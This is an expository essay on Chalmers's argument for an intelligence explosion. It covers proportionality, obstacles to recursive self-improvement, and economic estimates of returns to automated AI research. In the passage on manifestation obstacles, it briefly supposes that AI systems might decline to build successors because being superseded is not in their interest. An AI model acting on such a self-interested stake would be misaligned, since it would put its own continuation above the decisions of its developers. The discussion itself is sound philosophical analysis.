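# Chalmers's structural and correlation obstacles to an intelligence explosion

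## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of systems designs a more capable one. A generation is a single step in which one system designs its successor. Many writers call the event "the singularity", a word that also has other meanings, some of them rather mystical. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used the word only for this mechanism and gave an argument with numbered premises for expecting such an event. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called the article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. The subject is now also discussed outside academic journals. In September 2026, Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported a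 warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers wanted anyone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen to have to say where his argument fails. He did not claim to have proved that one will happen. Two of the argument's possible flaws concern ability itself: self-improvement could stall, or the ability that improves itself could increase without improving the abilities people care about.

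### Good's reasoning

The basic idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) described an "explosion" that would follow once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one. The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and predicts that such machines would design all the later ones.

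His argument takes three sentences. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon lie far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, with a proviso that Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains is nearly always missing from quotations: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (It is missing from Chalmers's quotation too.)

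Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition implicit. Chalmers spelled it out. Suppose people design a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than the best one people can design, and since people designed it, better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.

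### The three premises

Chalmers needed names for the rungs of this ladder. "AI" in his usage is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI.
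2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.

These premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers calls them the equivalence, extension and amplification premises.

Chalmers deliberately kept the time scales loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one half.

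Chalmers defines a defeater, by contrast, narrowly, and his argument depends on this. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a collective decision to stop, and a ban. If the word covered anything that prevents a singularity, his conclusion would be the nearly trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents one. On his definition, a system that lacks the ability to build a better successor is a counterexample to a premise, not a case of a defeater.

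Chalmers offered two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. He avoided the old dispute over whether such a system would really understand anything by defining intelligence, for this purpose, solely in terms of behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside it.

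The extension premise rests on what Chalmers called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction does not obviously qualify, since he observed that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is also doubtful, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, because people can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. The premise needs only a little extendibility, because it covers only the short step from AI to AI+.

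### Amplification and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an induction to argue for the step from AI+ to AI++. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ (delta) the margin by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence. Each later system in the series is created by its predecessor and exceeds it by at least δ. If every system in the series produces another, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then AI++ follows.

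Chalmers let δ be a ratio and AI++ be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundredfold, so a series of systems that improves by any constant ratio above one eventually reaches AI++. The premise that needs defending is that each system can create another that is more intelligent by that ratio. Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine can design a better one, not how much better, and if the improvements shrink quickly enough, the series levels off. To rule that out, Chalmers assumed what he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent can design systems that are at least 10 per cent more intelligent.

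A schoolteacher's joke shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recalled a teacher in a Berkeley audience who applied Good's argument to teaching. In this version, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, and the argument has the same form as Good's, so the fault must lie in the facts about teaching. Chalmers replied that it is far from clear that we can train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion must hold that designing AI differs from teaching in both respects.

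The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote one of the 26 articles to which Chalmers was replying, objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already fix a positive δ for every step, so the increases cannot dwindle. This is logically correct, but it shifts all the doubt about dwindling gains to the premise that a next system meeting the definition will exist. Chalmers accepted this, calling the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretting that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. Later critics did challenge this part of the argument. Thorstad, for example, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that its assumptions about growth are undersupported.

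### Two capacities in place of intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared across very different systems, which many people deny. Some psychologists hold that a single factor, *g*, lies at the core of human cognitive ability. Others think *g* is a statistical artefact, and even if it is real in humans, it may mean nothing when applied to machines. Chalmers avoided this dispute by dropping the word "intelligence". He argued that he needed only the notion of a cognitive capacity, a specific ability in which systems can be compared, and two capacities of the right kind.

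He called the two capacities G and H. (His G is unrelated to the psychologists' *g*.) G is a self-amplifying capacity: increases in G go with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have G. H is a correlated capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. In the new one, G might be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability. It is reasonable to think that people can create systems that program better than people do, that better programmers can create still better ones, and that programming skill correlates with skill at various kinds of reasoning. If so, both G and H explode.

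To make this exact, Chalmers defined a further quantity, G′ (G prime). A system's G′ is the highest value of G that it can give to a system it creates. If G measures how well a system programs, G′ measures how good a programmer it can build. The proportionality thesis then becomes a relation between the two, for which his term is strict tracking. G strictly tracks G′ if, for any two systems *a* and *b* in the relevant class,

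if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So if *a* programs twice as well as *b*, the best programmer *a* can build is at least twice as good as the best *b* can build. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can build something with more G than we have and strict tracking holds among the systems that descend from us by steps of increasing G.

Numbers make the induction easier to follow. Put human programming ability at 100, and suppose that the best programmer humans can build scores 110.

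1. Humanity is AI₀, with G = 100 and G′ = 110. It builds AI₁, with G = 110. The ratio δ is 110/100, or 1.1.
2. AI₁ has 1.1 times humanity's G. By strict tracking it has at least 1.1 times humanity's G′, which is 1.1 × 110 = 121.
3. AI₁ can therefore build AI₂ with G = 121, which is 1.1 times its own score.
4. AI₂ has 1.1 times the G of AI₁, so it has at least 1.1 times the G′ of AI₁, which makes 133.1. That is the score it can give to AI₃.

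The reasoning in the fourth step applies to every later step, so after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. With a gain of 10 per cent per generation, G passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation and a thousand times at the 73rd. H may lag behind G. If a hundredfold rise in reasoning ability (H) comes only with a thousandfold rise in programming ability (G), reaching it takes 73 generations.

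Chalmers's argument does not require proportionality to hold for every possible system or forever. Proportionality has to hold only for as many generations as the target requires, here seventy-three, and within one suitable class of systems. People must also be able to build a first member of that class above the human level, and each member must be able to build the next. The argument would therefore survive if brain emulations turned out to be a dead end, so long as some other kind of system, perhaps one that learns, met these conditions.

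The conclusion, however, depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that for any scale on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the scores above change from 100, 110, 121 to 2, 2.041, 2.083. The same systems now gain only about 2 per cent per generation, and that percentage is falling, so strict tracking no longer holds. Ord gives the example of computer chess, where progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. Chalmers responded by admitting only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent things are, so that a hundredfold rise amounts to something anyone would call superintelligence. This restriction is sensible, but we may not have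 intuitions about the intelligence of creatures far outside human experience.

The induction also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take about four years at one a month, but almost two and a half centuries at one every five years, which is too long to count as "soon after". Chalmers therefore added a premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains and so complete the later steps quickly. He distinguished this premise from what he called a speed explosion, an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in which machines design faster processors, which in turn let them design faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series fits within four years. An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. Ord treats the length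 of a generation as a separate variable and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generations shrink towards zero length. Chalmers's sense of "singularity" requires only a long enough run of generations at a reasonable pace.

### What could stop it

Chalmers summarized the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". All three terms are required, so each has a corresponding obstacle. A structural obstacle exists if no interesting capacity amplifies itself for long enough. A correlation obstacle exists if some capacity does, but the abilities people care about do not rise with it. A manifestation obstacle, or defeater, exists if systems able to create better successors never do so.

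Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious kind. Some are situational: a war or a technological accident halts progress, or resources run out, as they do for most feedback loops in nature (though he expected energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+). Others are motivational, and he considered these the most likely. People may lose the wish to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or AI+ systems may decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that being superseded is not in their interest. Chalmers granted that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build greater ones would be enough to keep the process going if it came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might hold it in check. When he raised the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the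 United States would not try to prevent AI+, since that would only improve a foreign power's chances of building it first.

Structural and correlation obstacles are easy to confuse. Suppose humans build a programmer that scores 110, and the best programmer it can build scores 111. This is a structural obstacle, because the gap is between programming ability (G) and the ability to create programmers (G′). Suppose instead that the series climbs on schedule to 10,000, but the last system is no better at science than the first. This is a correlation obstacle, because the loop worked and the gap is between G and scientific ability (H). People often object that a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. Chalmers counts this as a structural obstacle, though it sounds like a correlation obstacle, because design ability is what produces the next generation.

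## Structural obstacles to self-improvement

Chalmers described three overlapping ways self-improvement could stall. The first is limits in intelligence space, where people may already be close to the highest possible intelligence. The second is failure of takeoff, where higher levels may exist but lie beyond the reach of designers like us. The third is diminishing returns, where people may build something more intelligent than themselves, but each later generation adds less than the one before. He thought diminishing returns was perhaps the most serious obstacle, though his replies to all three together take up only about a page.

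### Limits in intelligence space

Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics and the principles of computation may set an upper limit on intelligence space, the range of all possible minds. He saw little reason to think that humans are near that limit, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had come close to it just recently. McDermott, who rejected the argument for superintelligence, conceded that it would be surprising if the least intelligence sufficient for civilization were also the most possible. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if the two were even close. These arguments make it likely that minds more intelligent than ours are possible, but they don't establish how much more intelligent, and AI++ would have to be far above the human level.

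The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that a series of machines beginning with ordinary AI can never arrive at AI++. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computers, cannot solve some problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that machines of this class can never create a machine of a more powerful class. He added that humans belong to the more powerful class, in which case AI will not reach even the human level.

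Chalmers answered that computational class does not determine intelligence. If humans are in the Turing class, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of it. He also pointed out that the theorem limits only what a machine can create by computing. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can carry out, an AI that can handle physical objects might build a device that uses them. He saw little reason to believe that humans belong to a higher class. If they do, some natural process must be responsible, and engineers could exploit it too. The point about mice and Einstein alone defeats the objection, because the kind of intelligence the argument concerns varies enormously within a single class.

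Hutter raised a better version of the worry, although he expected a singularity. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives every agent a score between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real agents could get ever closer to its score, which would be the limit of their progress on this scale.

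Games illustrate what such a limit might mean. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an agent could easily learn to play perfectly, and extra speed would then not make it more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can search every line of play to the end, so chess programs could keep improving without ever reaching the limit. Hutter considered the real world vastly richer than chess. He doubted that humans are near the top of his scale but could not rule it out, because behaviour that people once called irrational often turns out to be rational once one identifies the right goal. A ceiling in the formula is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion if humans are far enough below it.

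### Failure of takeoff

Even if much higher intelligence is possible, people may be unable to build the first system that surpasses them. Chalmers replied that his arguments for AI and AI+ give some reason to think that we are at a takeoff point for certain abilities, such as programming. He found it implausible that the limit of what we can create falls exactly at our own level. The takeoff point might even lie below our level, because a system much less intelligent than a person would start the same process if it could improve itself. His example was the Gödel machine, a design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber told the 2012 symposium that such machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was wary because the implementation lagged far behind the theory.

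Another contributor, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that nobody can design a system more intelligent than a human without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain by brute force with little theoretical understanding, and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

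McDermott objected that no method of producing intelligence is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to think of new and better methods, so no single method would have to be extendible without limit. This answers McDermott's objection as stated, but it assumes that the systems will keep finding such methods.

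McDermott also gave the objection a mathematical form, based on the conjecture that P≠NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in NP, the NP-complete ones, are not in P. McDermott defined an extendible method as one in which each step of improvement produces a program that solves, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size increasing at each step. If P≠NP, no such method exists.

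Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who were then writing a chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, agreed that P probably does not equal NP but denied that this matters. An intelligence explosion requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and humans cannot solve large NP-complete problems quickly either. Muehlhauser sent the rebuttal to McDermott, who accepted it. (They also report that, after a misunderstanding with the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article. Anyone who wants to examine his argument should use the corrected version on his Yale web page.)

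Progress could also get stuck a little above the starting point. A designer who makes only small changes, and keeps only those that help, will stop at a local maximum, where no small change is an improvement. This is like climbing to the top of a hill and stopping there, even if there is a much higher one nearby. Chalmers thought this unlikely to be a serious problem because intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of possible paths. The more kinds of small change there are, the less likely it is that none of them will help. He added that designers can also practise "hill-leaping", which means seeing a promising region some distance away and jumping straight to it. Some regions may be impossible to reach by climbing or leaping, but he expected the two together to take us far beyond the human level.

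The point about dimensions is good, but it shows only that a way up probably exists. A designer still has to find it among a vast number of ways down. Hill-leaping requires foresight, which is a large part of the design ability whose growth is in question. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the symposium, reports McDermott's view that advances in hardware design do not lie on a smooth surface, so breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable. If McDermott is right, designers will have to leap, often without knowing where to.

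### Diminishing returns

McDermott's objection, as Chalmers quotes it, concerned a series in which each increase is "exponentially smaller" than the one before. Such a series always approaches a limit, and the example of diminishing returns in Chalmers's original article is one: a gain of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Starting from 100, the scores are 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6, and no later system ever passes 121.4. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes the same point with larger steps: if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself infinitely often and never get beyond doubling its intelligence. (His figure assumes that the first improvement adds half of the starting level.)

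Now let the gains shrink more slowly, so that generation *n* gains 10/*n* per cent: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. This series has no ceiling, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. After *n* generations the score is close to 105 × *n*^0.1. To reach 10,000, a hundred times the starting level, *n*^0.1 must be about 95, which makes *n* about 6 × 10^19. At one generation per second that would take nearly two trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. For comparison:

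| Gain per generation | Generations to double | To rise tenfold | To rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 8 | 25 | 49 |
| 1% every time | 70 | 232 | 463 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10%/*n*) | about 620 | about 6 billion | about 6 × 10^19 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | never | never | never |

Faster generations help in only some of these cases. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. Gains of 10/*n* per cent add up to infinity, so if each generation also took half as long as the one before, the series would reach infinity in twice the time of the first generation, though no physical process could keep halving its generation time for 6 × 10^19 generations. If the gains themselves halve each generation, the series stays below 121.4 at any speed.

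Whether gains hold up or shrink in a field may depend on whether the underlying capacity is fixed. Discussing the superteacher parallel, Chalmers suggested that the capacity of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable, however good the teaching. A designer of machines can add memory and processors, so the parallel fails if hardware grows along with the designs, but it is much closer if hardware stays fixed. Hutter imagined a society of artificial minds with a fixed supply of computing power and found an intelligence explosion implausible there, even if the minds kept improving their algorithms.

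Returns can also diminish because the problems get harder. Walsh borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The problems that a system must solve to become more intelligent may grow in difficulty faster than the system grows in ability. Yampolskiy (2017) defends the singularity in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, but he also describes an early phase of large improvements that takes the "low-hanging fruit" and leaves later improvements rarer and smaller.

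Aleksander was a partial exception to Chalmers's complaint that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly contradicts the thesis. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander covered self-knowledge and how far off AI was, but not this point.

### The choice of scale

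Whether returns diminish depends partly on how one measures them. A logarithmic scale can make Chalmers's argument fail, and another change of scale can produce an explosion where the original scale shows none. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. If its intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it grows without limit as the program nears perfection. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only a tiny bit more intelligent. But he added that a tiny advantage might sometimes decide who survives or who has power.

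The same trick works on the series that halves its gains. Its distance from the ceiling of 121.4 starts at 21.4 and then falls to 11.4, 5.9 and 3.0, roughly halving each time. If we measure intelligence as one divided by that distance, it roughly doubles with every generation for ever, even though no system in the series would reach 122 on the original scale.

Changing the scale does not change what the machines can do. The substantive question is whether the series contains a machine with some specified ability, such as doing a year of the world's scientific work in a day, and how many generations come before it. Chalmers tries to keep the numbers tied to such questions by requiring that a measure fit our intuitions. This requirement rules out the trick just described, but it leaves room for argument about which of several reasonable scales to use, and proportionality may hold on one and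 fail on another.

### Speed and numbers

Chalmers argued that even if returns do diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. In his reply to the symposium, he imagined a being that could match in one second the whole output of the Manhattan Project, which took hundreds of geniuses five years. He thought the gap between this being and us would be at least as large as the gap between us and dogs, if not quite as large as the gap between us and mice. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so one way to build this being would be to run hundreds of minds, each no better than a human genius, at 158 million times human speed.

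This fallback has the great merit of not depending on the proportionality thesis, but it gives up some of the original conclusion. Chalmers had stipulated that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and he claimed only that "something quite close to a singularity" would follow. Hutter doubted that adding individuals helps as much as one might expect, since he saw no clear link between how many take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Fast thinking also doesn't speed up everything else. Much of the Manhattan Project's time went on building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and physicists thinking 158 million times faster could not have shortened that work by the same factor. The fallback is most convincing for work that consists almost entirely of thought, such as mathematics.

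### The Turing example

Chalmers offered one piece of evidence against diminishing returns. He wrote that fairly small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. Chalmers also expected a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that would make the next increase larger than 10 per cent. As Thorstad observes, that expectation merely restates the proportionality thesis, so the argument depends entirely on the Turing example.

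Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that the example comes from a single, very favourable moment in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Someone who expects returns to diminish can accept that they were high in Turing's day. The objection succeeds because Chalmers's argument depends on proportionality holding for dozens of generations, among systems far more capable than any human, while the example compares two humans. Early gains also can't establish whether growth has a ceiling, since the series that stops at 121.4 and the one that has no ceiling both begin with gains of 10 and then 5 per cent.

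Thorstad's other objection is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. He says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the two do not rise together even among humans. Walsh had made a similar complaint about the singularity in general, accusing its proponents of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence (quoted in Yampolskiy).

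Chalmers can avoid this problem by taking design ability, rather than intelligence, as the capacity that grows. Thorstad considers this reply and argues that the example still fails, for two reasons. First, Turing's computers could not design anything, or at least not obviously, so they are no evidence of how design ability passes from a designer to its product. Second, it is hard to call the difference between Turing and an average person small when the best evidence of its size is what Turing designed. If we judge designers by their designs, the example shows only that a large difference in ability goes with a large difference in results, which is compatible with diminishing returns. Using an independent measure, such as an intelligence test, brings back the original problem that many clever people designed no computers.

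Thorstad's objections refute the example but not the induction. It is still reasonable to think that intelligence above the human level is possible and that people can build a system that has it. The proportionality thesis, however, is left with little support except its intuitive appeal, and Chalmers himself claimed only "some plausibility" for it. A weaker thesis would have been enough for his argument. If gains per generation fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then stayed there, the proportionality thesis would be false, but a hundredfold rise would take at most 463 generations. At one generation a month, that is under 39 years, which is still "soon after" on his definition. A critic therefore has to show that returns diminish quickly, and a defender has to show that they do not. Good's reasoning doesn't settle the question, since it gives no rate.

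## Estimates of the returns to AI research

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed to study the missing rate as an economist would. He quoted Chalmers's remark that the proportionality thesis is the key issue and restated it as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment". If a system uses its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra intelligence does it gain for the next round? Yudkowsky asked people on every side of the debate to draw a curve for this return and to say which historical facts would prove their curve wrong.

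His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in a reactor depends on k, roughly the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, each doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each round as well as the return on it.

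Yudkowsky sketched what different values of k might mean for AI. If k is below 1, each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI researchers join a world economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually. If k is far above 1, the first system to earn a sustainable return on its own improvement quickly becomes vastly more intelligent. As evidence for high returns, he cited human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was heavily simplified, and he did not expect a precise answer because nobody understood thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium.

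### Reasons to expect low returns

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect low returns. He first argues that it is an extraordinary claim that growth will continue until machines exceed us as we exceed mice, so those who make it bear the burden of proof and must show more than that it is possible. Fast growth often levels off. A famous model published in 1960 projected that the world's population would grow towards infinity by 2026.

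His best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He suggests that research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years, but only because of enormous increases in labour and capital, as the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

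Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and he expects hardware to reach physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had grown as fast as hardware, it would have increased about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he asks what notion of intelligence could make that true.

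The objection about linear gains depends on the choice of scale, as do claims about progress in computer chess. The evidence from chips is more serious, but it comes from companies that had to hire every additional researcher. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in software would enlarge the research workforce, so research productivity would have to fall faster than the workforce grew to prevent acceleration.

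### How r works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses this comparison as a single number, r. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI systems do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. The number r is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

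A toy model shows how r works. Suppose research is measured in papers and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, who together write papers twice as fast. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, it takes 3/2 as long, so the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, it takes 1.5/2 as long, so the second takes a month and a half. The lengths then add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, which approaches eight months but never exceeds it.

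| Papers needed, compared with the last doubling | r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | progress slows down |
| 2 times as many | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.71 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | progress speeds up, with a limit at 8 months |

If each doubling needs *m* times as many papers as the last, r is 1/log₂ *m*. Returns diminish in every row of the table, because each doubling needs more papers than the one before. An r above 1 is compatible with diminishing returns, since it means only that each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

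Chalmers's argument does not need an r above 1. In the top row of the table, where progress slows down, software becomes a hundred times as efficient in about five years and a thousand times in about nineteen, which meets Chalmers's definition of "soon after". But a thousandfold gain in efficiency allows a thousand times as many AI researchers to run without making each one more intelligent, so Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

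### Estimates from past research

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer vision, Forethought put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. In the toy model's terms, each doubling took about 1.6 times as much research effort as the last, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 2.4. That range includes the break-even ratio of 2, so the estimate favours acceleration but doesn't establish it.

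*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Only one of the three uncertainty ranges lies wholly above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such values after full automation and there were no other obstacles, the first doubling would take four and a half months and each later doubling about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

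All these figures describe human researchers in the past, and Chan and colleagues list reasons why r might differ in future. AI companies bought far more computing power every year during the period studied, and some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on those extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them could raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields. They also measured how efficiently developers train models, although the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently a model runs.

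A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), separates two quantities that r combines. Efficiency is the research output of each unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Tadepalli objects that the usual models let quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

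The central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. That percentage depends on how the ranges are chosen, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations do show that the historical data leave the outcome very uncertain. Knowing the speed of efficiency gains exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The earlier estimates that Tadepalli compares also fall on both sides of 1, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

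### The length of a generation

Ord also uses the letter r, but for an exponent. He writes the growth of AI capability *A* as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^r, so capability grows faster than exponentially if r is above 1. Both versions of r can be calculated from two quantities used in the economics of innovation. Lambda (λ) measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at once, and beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The toy model's r is λ/β, and Ord's is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the toy model's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.25.

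Predictions of speed depend on more than λ/β, because the same ratio can go with different rates of acceleration. The forecast of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half uses a λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. With λ at 1 and the same λ/β, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

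The toy model fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. By Ord's theorem, this is possible only if generations shrink towards zero length, which Ord considers very unlikely. An AI system might rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but a better method of pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months to produce a better model, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

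If generation times reach a minimum while each generation still improves on the last by a constant ratio, Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally flatten as the systems near some limit. Growth can therefore be explosive without becoming infinite. For example, capability gains of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would be faster than exponential but would not show that a mathematical singularity was coming.

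### Bottlenecks in computing power

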